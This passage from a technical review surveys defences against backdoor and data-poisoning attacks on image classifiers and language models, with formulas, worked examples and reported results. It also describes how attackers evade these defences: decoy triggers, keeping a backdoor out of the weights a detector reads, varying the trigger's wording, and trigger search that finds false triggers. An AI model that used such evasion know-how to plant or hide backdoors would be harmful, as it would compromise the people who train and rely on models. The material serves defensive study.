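Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version for an easier task, deciding whether a dataset contains any poison at all. Their defender even knows the exact distribution of clean samples. If the poisoned distribution may overlap the clean one by up to $\beta$, and there are $|\mathcal X|$ possible samples, a detector that works against every attack with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ needs roughly

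$$N\gtrsim\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training samples. There are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images of CIFAR-10's size, so $N$ would be a number with about 3,700 digits. To see why, imagine an attacker who draws poisoned samples from a secret selection of perfectly normal images. Each one looks clean, and only repetitions could give the attacker away.

That attacker might not get a working backdoor, and the theorem does not require one. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed against particular attacks. The bound also disappears when the two distributions do not overlap, an assumption Pan and colleagues make in their argument for ASSET.

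A defender therefore wants the assumption that an attacker would find hardest to violate. Adaptive-Blend violates the assumption that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters, and using a hat as the trigger violates the assumption that triggers are small. Khaddaj and colleagues wanted an assumption that an attacker could violate only by weakening the attack.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

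They define a feature as any function that assigns 1 to images that have some property and 0 to the rest. They measure its effect through the margin, which is the network's score for an image's label in the dataset minus its highest score for any other class. A poisoned frog picture labelled "truck" therefore has a high margin when the network confidently classifies it as a truck.

Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on images with feature $\phi$ when the network has trained on a random subset of the data that contains exactly $k$ other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

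$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. Khaddaj and colleagues also measured the strength of a trigger, a small red square on CIFAR-10 images, by training 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned dataset. The margin of poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the training half, while the margin of clean images stayed flat.

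Their main assumption compares the trigger with every other feature that occurs in the same number of images, $p$. If each random subset contains a share $\alpha$ of the dataset, usually one half, then

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p)\ge s_\phi(\alpha p)+\delta$$

for some positive $\delta$. They justify this by the success of the attack. Without poison, the network rarely gives triggered images the attacker's label, and with all $p$ poisoned images it usually does, so the margin must rise somewhere in between. However, it need not rise at $\alpha p$, where the assumption requires it. The rise per image also shrinks as the attacker adds more poison. A total gain of 10 is 0.1 per image for 100 poisoned images, but only 0.004 for 2,500.

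### Predicting a network's output from its training set

Measuring the strength of a known feature is easy, but the defender does not know which images contain the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use datamodels, from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*. A datamodel predicts the margin on one image $j$ from nothing but the list of samples $S'$ used in training:

$$\mathbb E\big[f(j;S')\big]\approx\sum_{i\in S'}W_{ij}$$

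The weight $W_{ij}$ estimates how much training on sample $i$ raises the margin on image $j$. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues train many networks on random subsets, record the margins and fit a linear regression, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. If $j$ is a training image, they use only the networks that did not train on it.

With 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks, the sum's predictions for new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the true average margins. It is surprising that a simple sum works for deep networks, and Ilyas and colleagues do not explain why it does. Every network yields a margin for every image, so the same networks can be used to fit all the datamodels. For 50,000 training images, the weights form a matrix $W$ with 2.5 billion entries.

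The strength of a feature now follows from $W$. All the random subsets have the same size, so one more image with the feature means one fewer without it. The gain for image $j$ is the average weight of the images with the feature minus the average weight of the others:

$$\frac1p\sum_{i\in\Phi}W_{ij}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}W_{ij}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of images with the feature and $n$ is the size of the dataset. Averaging this over all $j$ in $\Phi$ gives the estimated strength.

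### The submatrix problem

If the trigger is the strongest feature, the defender can look for the set of $p$ images with the highest estimated strength. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sample $i$ belongs to the set, meaning that it counts as poisoned, and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant factor, the problem is

$$\max_{v\in\{0,1\}^n,\;\sum_i v_i=p}\;v^\top Wv-\frac pn\,\mathbf 1^\top Wv$$

The first term adds up the entries of $W$ whose row and column both belong to the set, which together form a submatrix. The second term subtracts a share $p/n$ of the full column totals, roughly what the submatrix would contain if the influence on these images came evenly from the whole dataset. Since $v_i^2=v_i$, one can move this correction onto the diagonal of $W$ and write the whole objective as the sum of a submatrix:

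$$v^\top\Big[W-\operatorname{diag}\Big(\frac pn\,\mathbf 1^\top W\Big)\Big]v$$

$W$ is the same for every split because all training takes place beforehand. The indicators still depend on each other, since the value of including one image depends on which others are in the set.

Take four images, of which A and B are poisoned. Each row shows the effect of training on one image:

| Training on | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C | Margin of D |
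|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | – | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Column total | 4 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

With $p=2$, the correction is half the column totals:

| Set | Submatrix sum | Correction | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C, D | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| A, C or B, C | 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| A, D or B, D | 3 | 8 | −5 |

C and D have the larger submatrix sum, but only because D is a difficult image that benefits from any extra training data. A and B benefit from each other but not from the other samples, so the corrected objective selects them.

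### The theorem and its condition

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned set is the unique best solution if the datamodels are accurate enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on their mean squared error. The estimated strength of any feature is then off by at most $C\sqrt\varepsilon\,n^{1/4}$, where $C$ is a constant. The theorem requires

$$\delta>2pC\sqrt\varepsilon\,n^{1/4}$$

so that the errors cannot lift another set above the poisoned one. The factor $p$ arises because the proof adds up strengths over $p$ images. If $\delta$ is a difference between average strengths, as in the main assumption, the factor cancels and $\delta>2C\sqrt\varepsilon\,n^{1/4}$ is enough.

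Even this weaker condition is very hard to meet. Any set of images counts as a feature, including the poisoned set with one image swapped for a clean one. If the poisoned images all help each other equally, that set is weaker than the true one by only about $2/p$ of the trigger's strength. With 75 poisoned images among 50,000 and a trigger strength of 0.01, $\delta$ is at most about 0.0003, and $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00001. Khaddaj and colleagues mention allowing only "valid" features, but the search would then need a way to recognise them. The theorem explains why the objective favours the poisoned images, but it doesn't guarantee that a defender with real datamodels will find them.

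### Searching without knowing the number of poisoned images

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Khaddaj and colleagues cite *Mining a Sub-Matrix of Maximal Sum* (2017) for this, although that problem allows the rows and columns to be different sets of any size. Finding the best set is still NP-hard without that freedom. If $W$ records which members of a network are linked and everyone has equally many links, the problem is to find the $p$ members with the most links among themselves. This includes the clique problem, which is known to be NP-hard. A commercial solver needed several days for each case.

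The method uses a local search instead. It starts from a random set of the required size and repeatedly swaps one member for one non-member, choosing the swap that raises the objective most, until no swap raises it. In the four-image example, a search that starts from A and C replaces C with B and finds the poisoned pair. A search that starts from C and D stops immediately, because every swap lowers the objective. The other four starting pairs all lead to A and B.

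Many random starts therefore help, and they also offer a way around the unknown $p$. Khaddaj and colleagues try ten sizes, doubling from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 starts each. The score of image $i$ is

$$s_i=\sum_{k}\frac1k\sum_{l=1}^{1000}v_i^{k,l}$$

where $v_i^{k,l}$ is 1 if the $l$-th search for a set of size $k$ ended with image $i$ in the set. Each search distributes a total score of 1 among the members of its final set, so large sets do not dominate.

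Computing the score doesn't require knowing the poisoning ratio, but deciding which images to delete does. Khaddaj and colleagues delete the 10% of images with the highest scores, but 20% in one experiment because they knew it contained more poison, whereas a defender would have to guess the ratio.

Most of the computation goes into the datamodels. Each experiment trained 100,000 networks at about 40 seconds each, which took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. *TRAK* (2023) estimates the same influences with much less computation. It approximates a trained network by a linear model, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over a few networks. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its quality is comparable to that of datamodels. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used TRAK to score 80 million text samples with only three trained models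 of each size.

It is unclear whether these scores would be good enough for the submatrix search. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that TRAK makes large errors but still separates very influential samples from unimportant ones. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports a backdoor test on a language model in which TRAK found only 10% to 20% of the poisoned samples, compared with about 10% for a random choice. That test ranked samples directly by influence, without looking for a group whose members reinforce each other.

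### Results on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues ran eight experiments, all on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-9. The triggers were a single black pixel, a 3-by-3 black square, and a set of three small patterns. When the set is used, each poisoned training image contains one of the patterns and each test image contains all three. Experiments 1 to 4 change the labels. Experiments 5 and 6 use the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, and experiments 7 and 8 use the same attack without its distortion step.

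In the table, the "true set" column shows how well the estimated strengths separate poisoned from clean images when the poisoned set is known. The next column gives the AUROC of the actual search. The last three columns give attack success rates. The final one is the rate after cleaning with inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), an older method that assumes poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

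| Experiment | Poisoning ratio | AUROC, true set | AUROC, search | Success before | Success after | Success after ISPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, changed labels | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 87.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2, changed labels | 5% | 0.609 | 0.923* | 96.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 3, changed labels | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 50.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 4, changed labels | 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 99.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
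| 5, label-consistent | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 6, label-consistent | 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 58.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 7, no distortion | 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 26.1% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| 8, no distortion | 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 26.1% |

*After a change to the datamodels, described below.

The method stopped all eight attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better in the first six experiments, where it lost less than one point. It failed in the last two, probably because their poisoned images are ordinary pictures with correct labels and do improve accuracy on clean data. These two experiments are the best evidence for the strongest-feature assumption, since it held where ISPL's assumption did not.

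The method is less convincing as a detector. Khaddaj and colleagues don't report a TPR or FPR, and the AUROC of the search was only 0.744 in experiment 3 and 0.802 in experiment 4. If the deleted tenth of the data had included every poisoned image, the AUROC would have been at least 0.9, so at least a tenth of the poisoned images must have stayed in the data in both experiments. The attacks still failed after retraining. Perhaps the search finds the images that reinforce each other most, and the ones it misses contribute little to the backdoor.

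The gap between the two AUROC columns shows how much the approximate search lowers AUROC. In experiment 3, the estimated strengths separated the images almost perfectly once the poisoned set was known, but the search often ended at a different set.

The high AUROC values for the true set show only that poisoned images help each other more than they help clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues take them as evidence that the trigger is the strongest feature, but a natural feature could be stronger and the AUROC would still be close to 1.

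### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

Experiment 2 failed at first because its training data contained too many poisoned images. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* plots the margin for training halves with 1,228 to 1,242 poisoned images, and the line is flat. The network had already learned the trigger completely, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was zero. Linear scores are badly suited to such cases. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) makes a related point, criticising influence scores that add up over a group for ignoring how training samples interact.

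Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% solved the problem and raised the AUROC for the true set to 0.993. Ilyas and colleagues explain that if the data contains many pictures of planes against a blue sky, a network trained on half of the data recognises such planes anyway, and no single picture seems to matter. A smaller subset may leave out most of these pictures, which makes the group's effect visible. But Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to try several subset sizes, each with its own collection of trained networks, without knowing which size gives the right answer.

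Weak triggers are a different problem. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that any feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to prefer the trigger. This fits their view of triggers as ordinary features, but it doesn't help a defender who wants to find what an attacker planted. An attacker's trigger can work without being the strongest feature in the dataset. Adaptive-Blend would be an obvious test. The images it relabels probably lower the margins of the triggered images that keep their correct labels, so the trigger's average strength over all images containing it could be close to zero. None of the eight experiments includes this attack, or any trigger that covers the whole image.

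When very few images are poisoned, they are harder to distinguish from other small groups of images that strongly affect each other, and CIFAR-10 seems to contain many such groups. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that for a fifth of test images, removing fewer than 40 particular training images would change the prediction. Human annotators also judged that about 10% of test images came from the same scene as a training image. Groups of near-duplicates within the training set could affect each other as strongly as 25 Narcissus images do.

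The smallest number of poisoned images in the experiments is hard to determine. In the red-square example, with a stated ratio of 1%, the plotted training halves contain 24 to 52 poisoned images. That suggests a total of about 75, whereas 1% of the whole dataset would be 500, so the stated ratios apparently do not all refer to the whole dataset. If so, the method has worked with about as few poisoned images as BadNets needs, but not with as few as Narcissus uses. An attacker with fewer images may have to use a more conspicuous trigger. In the simplified network analysed in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), the trigger has to be two to four times as strong when the poisoned share is reduced to a sixteenth of its original value.

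Strong natural shortcuts are the hardest case, because the method is designed to find them. On a clean dataset, it would still rank the images by their strongest common feature and delete the top tenth. All eight experiments contained poison, so they don't measure the false alarm rate on clean datasets. Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all work on backdoor defences for this omission. An attacker might also plant a second, stronger trigger as a decoy, so that its images make up much of the deleted tenth.

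## Language-model and image–text training data

The submatrix search requires only a record of which samples each model trained on and what the trained model predicted, so in principle it could work on text, though it would require training a great many language models. MSPC is harder to transfer because its score multiplies pixel values. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Doubling a token's number in that vocabulary gives an unrelated token, not a stronger version of the same one.

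The shared mask has no direct counterpart in text either, because a trigger phrase may appear at the start of one review and the end of another. Mask values between 0 and 1 have no obvious meaning, since a defender can keep or delete a word but cannot partly keep it.

### A discrete inner problem

If $\mu$ is the trigger phrase itself, the inner problem is to choose $k$ tokens from the vocabulary. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of candidates at up to $150{,}000^k$, or more than three quadrillion for three tokens. Gradient descent cannot move gradually from one word to another, so *Patronus* (2025), a defence for pretrained language models, uses gradients only to guide its choice of which words to swap.

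A solver can also work on the model's internal representation of words, which is continuous, instead of the words themselves. *BEEAR* (2024) does this with a bi-level problem. The inner problem finds a single shift that, when added to the representation of the last few tokens, makes the model give harmful answers to many different requests. The outer problem adjusts the model's weights so that it answers safely despite the shift. The shift stands for the trigger, much like the mask in MSPC. But because the outer variables are the model's weights, BEEAR repairs the model without identifying any poisoned samples.

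A literature search found no method that fits a text trigger and sample indicators jointly. The closest methods find a suspicious word first and then discard the samples that contain it. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) lists the most influential words in each sample, picks the most suspicious word overall and removes every sample whose list includes it. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) looks for words or grammatical structures that occur with one label far more often than expected by chance. Neither method revises its choice of word after marking the samples.

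A joint method would be more useful for triggers without fixed wording, such as a writing style, than for a fixed phrase, since anyone who knows the phrase can find the samples with an ordinary text search. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the gradient that each fine-tuning sample produces and flags samples whose gradient is spread over unusually many directions, without looking for a trigger.

### Weighting fine-tuning examples by their effect on trusted data

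Bi-level optimisation is already in use for language-model data, but with trusted examples in place of a trigger. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, consider a company that fine-tunes a safety-trained model on data from its customers, some of it harmful. Each of the $N$ fine-tuning examples $z_i$ gets a weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$, and the weights are positive and add up to 1:

$$\min_\omega\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

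The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the example's response a high probability. The inner problem fine-tunes the model's parameters $\theta$ on the weighted examples. The outer problem chooses the example weights so that the resulting model does well on $M$ trusted examples. Meta-Sift, by contrast, has no trusted data to judge its example weights by.

### The penalty solver

Shen and colleagues use a penalty method, because computing a hypergradient through the fine-tuning of a model with billions of parameters would take too much memory. Writing $G(\omega,\theta)$ for the weighted fine-tuning loss, and leaving out a constant factor, they solve

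$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\;(1-\rho)\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\ell(\theta;z_i^{\text{safe}})+\rho\,\Big[G(\omega,\theta)-\min_{\theta'}G(\omega,\theta')\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on trusted data. The bracketed term is the usual penalty for how far the model is from its optimum on the weighted fine-tuning data. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. It can start small and increase during training, so that the model first fits the trusted data and then moves closer to a true solution of the inner problem.

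To estimate the minimum inside the bracket, the solver trains a second copy of the model, $\hat\theta$, on the weighted fine-tuning data alone. The main model trains on both kinds of data. An example's weight then falls or rises according to the difference

$$\ell(\theta;z_i)-\ell(\hat\theta;z_i)$$

Suppose the model predicts a single number and the loss is half the squared error. The trusted example is a 1, the fine-tuning examples are a 1 and a 5 with equal weights, and $\rho$ is 0.5. After training, the second copy predicts 3 and the main model predicts 2. The 5 has a loss of 4.5 in the main model and 2 in the copy, so its weight falls. The 1 has a loss of 0.5 in the main model and 2 in the copy, so its weight rises. Fitting the trusted data has raised the loss on the 5, and the method treats this as a sign that the 5 conflicts with that data.

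Because the second copy takes up a lot of memory, Shen and colleagues also offer a version without it, which they use in their experiments. They assume that a large enough model can fit every example perfectly whatever the weights are, so the minimum is always close to zero. The weights then depend only on the loss in the main model. This gives the same order in the example above, but it can lower the weight of a harmless example because it is difficult. With the second copy, such an example would have a high loss in both models and keep its weight.

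*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) keeps the second copy and restarts the main model from it in every round. It uses the method to weight synthetic dialogues by quality. A small network computes the weights from the whole dialogue, whereas Meta-Sift's network receives only the loss.

### Tests on harmful data, but not on backdoors

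Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary pairs of instructions and responses with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, then kept the 80% with the highest weights. This removed about 22,400 pairs, close to the number of unsafe ones. They then had GPT-4 choose between the resulting model's answers and those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B won 69.3% of comparisons when fine-tuned on SEAL's selection and 56.3% when fine-tuned on a random selection of the same size. For Merlinite-7B, the figures were 61.5% and 50.0%.

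Some of the benefit may come from fine-tuning on less data. In a further test on Merlinite, fine-tuning on a random fifth of the data improved safety by 15.2 points, slightly more than fine-tuning on the fifth that SEAL selected. When both methods kept 80%, SEAL improved safety by 15.7 to 19.1 points and random selection by 5.0. Win rates do not measure how many of the 22,000 unsafe examples SEAL removed, so they cannot be compared with a detector's TPR and FPR.

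Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, solve the same bi-level problem, also without the second copy. On the same mixture, their selection gave a loss of 0.85 on trusted data, compared with 0.92 for random selection and 0.94 for training on everything. They also tested it on an instruction dataset of uneven quality. In an extended version, the model writes new responses to some questions, so the dataset can keep useful questions that had bad responses. This lowered the loss to between 0.82 and 0.84.

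The training data in these papers' main experiments includes harmful or low-quality examples, but no backdoored ones. There is good reason to doubt that the results would carry over to backdoors. Training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, which conflicts with the trusted data, whereas training on backdoored examples makes it behave badly only when the trigger appears. If the trusted data lacks the trigger, a model can learn the backdoor and still do well on the outer objective.

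The theory in Xiao and colleagues' paper has the same gap. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the best solution puts all the weight on "useful" examples. An example is useful if some model can fit it perfectly while reaching the lowest possible loss on the trusted data. A well-made backdoored example meets this definition. Dropping the second copy could make this worse, because networks often learn triggers quickly, and poisoned examples with a low loss would gain weight.

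### Searching a trained model for its trigger phrase

Other work leaves the training data aside and looks for the trigger in the finished model. Li and colleagues study language models that choose from a fixed list of one-word answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The defender has a few clean examples but not the training set. For a suspected target answer $t$, the method looks for the phrase $z$ with the lowest score

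$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

$M_t$ is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the target answer, averaged over clean examples from other classes with the phrase $z$ added. It is low if $z$ works as a trigger. But a word like "magnificent" also pushes the model's answer for a review towards "positive", even without a backdoor. The penalty $C_t$ therefore measures whether $z$ moves the model's internal features towards those of genuine members of the target class.

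The trigger in one poisoned model was "Tell me seriously". $M_t$ alone ranked "Effective" first among about 30,000 tokens and "seriously" 830th. Adding the penalty moved "Effective" down to 2,354th and "seriously" up to second. The search keeps the 20 best tokens, extends them one token at a time, and stops when the score no longer improves much.

Li and colleagues planted this phrase in ten models for each setting, for a total of 30 trigger tokens per setting. The search recovered 22 to 30 of them with the penalty and at most 15 without it. In each setting, it wrongly flagged at most two of the ten clean models with the penalty and at least eight without it. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports a similar recovery of 24 to 30 tokens for the same phrase in models that write summaries.

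The search took 1,400 minutes for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. A version that optimises internal representations took 20 minutes, but it returns lists of numbers, which a defender cannot look up in the training data. Both versions missed the backdoor in all ten models when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty rules out such words. That attack was less stealthy, though, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%.

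False triggers are a bigger problem in tests on *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering requests that the model should refuse. In the simplest test, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

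This overstates what a defender could achieve, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger. Their gradient-based searches, which were not given the trigger, never recovered it and instead found strings that break the model's safety training in general.

In some models, many candidates work as triggers even though they were not planted. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, candidates other than the planted trigger had a median success rate of 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. Hughes and colleagues therefore add a second test, which measures how strongly the opposite of the unwanted behaviour, such as refusal, depends on the input and the model's weights together. Planted triggers tend to weaken this dependence. Keeping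 only candidates that reduced it by at least 20% removed most of the false triggers and nearly none of the planted ones.

Searching the training set for a phrase that activates a backdoor may not find the poisoned samples. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. A defender who discovered that "Barack Obama" activated the backdoor and searched the training set for that name would miss the poisoned samples.

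*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to rank trigger tokens from the model's weights without running the model. However, when an attacker kept the backdoor out of the weights the method reads, recovery fell to 0 of 16 and the attack was no less effective.

### Filtering image–text pairs

Models that connect pictures and language train on images with captions or other text, which gives a filter two descriptions of each example to compare. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, use this to filter a dataset before anyone trains on it. Their method has no bi-level problem and needs neither clean data nor the poisoning ratio. It represents images and texts with a fixed, publicly available network and computes six features for each example:

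- how similar its text is to the texts of similar images
- how similar its image is to the images of similar texts
- how much its neighbours differ when the search goes through images first or through texts first
- how much its similarity to its neighbours drops between image and text
- how common its most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset
- how much deleting one phrase improves the match with the texts of similar images

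TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts, for each example, how many rankings place it in their top tenth. It then chooses one ranking and decides what fraction of the examples, starting from the top, to treat as suspicious. For each candidate fraction $p$, let $c$ be the average count inside that fraction minus the average outside it. TraceGuard picks the $p$ that maximises $p(c-2)$, provided $c$ is at least 1. If the top 5% have an average count of 4, the rest average 0.32 and $p(c-2)$ is 0.084. If the top 20% have an average count of 2.2, $p(c-2)$ is only 0.025, so TraceGuard would choose 5% over 20%.

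TraceGuard next looks for phrases that many suspicious examples share but that are uncommon elsewhere, and forms a new set from all the examples that contain them. This step comes closest to the alternation in MSPC, but there is only one round and the two steps do not share an objective. For attacks without a repeated phrase, TraceGuard looks instead for a sharp drop in the feature values. Against one attack, MP-Nav, refining the set raised the TPR from 5% to 100% and lowered the FPR from 20.1% to 4.4%.

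Over 19 attacks, TraceGuard averaged a TPR of 98.4% and an FPR of 5.4%, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the best competing filter. After training on the filtered data, the measure of attack success was at most 1% for 13 of the attacks. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned examples from ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack remained as successful as it was before filtering. TraceGuard also missed the poison from BadCLIP++ at all four tested poisoning ratios below 5%. An attacker who knew the method and varied the wording of a text-based attack reduced the TPR to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering.

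On datasets without any poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they all came from one source, and 20% when they came from several. The procedure always removes some examples, because it falls back on the smallest fraction it tested if no fraction separates the examples clearly enough. A defender therefore cannot treat flagged examples as evidence that the dataset was poisoned.

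## How the methods compare, with each other and with simpler detectors

TraceGuard needs no second optimisation problem, and neither do several recent detectors for images. Comparing the five main image methods helps show what the second problem adds. The computational requirements are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Inner variable | Outer variable | Solver | Clean data needed | Threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
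| MSPC | One mask for all images | A 0-or-1 indicator per image | Alternating | None | Fixed at zero | One trained network, then roughly 110 gradient evaluations per image |
| Meta-Sift | Weights of a classifier | About 300 parameters of a weighting network | One-step unrolling | None | User sets the size of the selection | About 500 seconds |
| ASSET | Small network that picks suspicious images from a batch | Weights of the detector | Alternating | 1,000 unlabelled images | Automatic | One trained network, then 30 minutes |
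| ASD | Temporary copy of the classifier | The classifier and its two data pools | Alternating, with a one-pass look-ahead | 100 labelled images | Half the dataset in each pool | About 10,000 seconds, including the final classifier |
| Submatrix | None | A 0-or-1 indicator per image | Local search | None | User sets the share to delete | 100,000 small networks, about a day on 16 graphics processors |

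Only MSPC and Meta-Sift pose a strictly bi-level problem. Meta-Sift's solver uses one training step to estimate how the inner solution will change, while MSPC's solver does not account for that change. ASSET's inner network does not depend on the outer detector, and the submatrix method has no inner problem. ASD keeps re-sorting the data and training its classifier, but it has no outer objective that scores a split by the classifier it produces.

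Pal and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier defences and found that none could identify poisoned samples without clean data or a manually set threshold. In the table, only MSPC needs neither. A Meta-Sift user can freely choose the size of a small selection, but would need to know the proportion of poisoned images to select all the clean ones and treat the rest as poisoned.

### Picking clean samples and finding poisoned ones

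When Pal and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on BadNets, it was accurate at selecting a small number of clean images but less accurate at selecting 80% to 100% of the clean images. They argue that picking out a tenth of the clean images is much easier than picking out a tenth of the poisoned ones because clean images are abundant.

A simple model with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a detector's suspicion scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 for clean images and on 2 for poisoned ones. The AUROC is then 0.92, which is respectable. The same ranking gives these selections:

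| Selection | Size | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Least suspicious | 1,000 | 0.15 poisoned images |
| Least suspicious | 4,500 | 3 poisoned images |
| Least suspicious | 36,000 | 570 poisoned images |
| Least suspicious | 45,000 | 1,940 poisoned images |
| Most suspicious | 500 | 21 clean images |
| Most suspicious | 5,000 | 1,940 clean images |

About 0.06% of the 4,500 least suspicious images are poisoned, while 4% of the 500 most suspicious ones are clean. The model is symmetric between the two groups, so this difference comes entirely from their sizes. A detector can therefore supply an almost perfectly clean base set and still miss well over a third of the poisoned images when it has to find them all.

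In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) deleted the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked least likely to be clean. Their CIFAR-10 data contained 500 poisoned images from attacks without a trigger, which try to get one particular test image misclassified. The deleted images included between 24 and 105 poisoned ones on average, depending on the attack. This was better than random deletion, which would have removed about 10, but it left at least 79% of the poisoned images in place. On Tiny ImageNet, the ranking did hardly better than chance.

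### Testing stability with dropout or noise

Like MSPC, some single-level detectors look for predictions that survive disturbance, but they do not fit a mask. PSBD (2025) applies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and flags images whose predictions barely shift. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with twelve attacks, where it averaged a TPR of 74% and an FPR of 20%. It found at least 90% of the poisoned images in nine attacks but at most 14% in the other three, which were clean-label attacks. In clean-label attacks, the network can partly rely on an image's ordinary features to predict its label.

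RPP, from Lin and colleagues, makes three noisy copies of an image and records the largest change in any class probability for each copy. The score is the average of the three changes, and it should be low for poisoned images. For example, if the probability of "truck" is 0.99 for the original and 0.97, 0.95 and 0.99 for the noisy copies, and no other class changes more, the score is 0.02.

RPP sets its threshold at the sixth-lowest score among 100 clean images and flags every training image that scores no higher. The score of a new clean image is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 intervals separated by those 100 scores, and six of those intervals lie below the threshold. The expected FPR is therefore 6/101, or 5.9%.

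In the CIFAR-10 tests with equal class sizes, however, the FPR averaged 9.1% over ten attacks and reached 19.6% for Narcissus. The calculation assumes that the 100 clean images behave like the clean images in the training set. But the network has presumably not trained on those 100 images, and predictions tend to be more stable on images it has trained on. More of the clean training images would then fall below the threshold.

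Lin and colleagues also present a certificate, which is supposed to guarantee that RPP detects any trigger $\delta$ of at least a certain size:

$$\|\delta\|_2\;\ge\;R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The network assigns the target label to the triggered image with probability $p$, and to a noisy copy without the trigger with probability at most $\bar p_t$. In practice, $\zeta$ is the detection threshold.

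But the proof establishes something else. It shows that the score of a triggered image is *at least*

$$p-\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

If the trigger is smaller than $R$, this lower limit exceeds the threshold and RPP misses the image. A larger trigger brings the limit below the threshold, but the score can still be above it, so the theorem identifies triggers that are too small to detect without guaranteeing that RPP detects larger ones. For example, $R$ is 2.3 when $\sigma=1$, $p=1$, $\zeta=0.5$ and $\bar p_t=0.01$, which corresponds to changing each of the 75 colour values in a 5-by-5 patch by 0.27. The certification procedure also needs the trigger as an input, and a defender doesn't have it.

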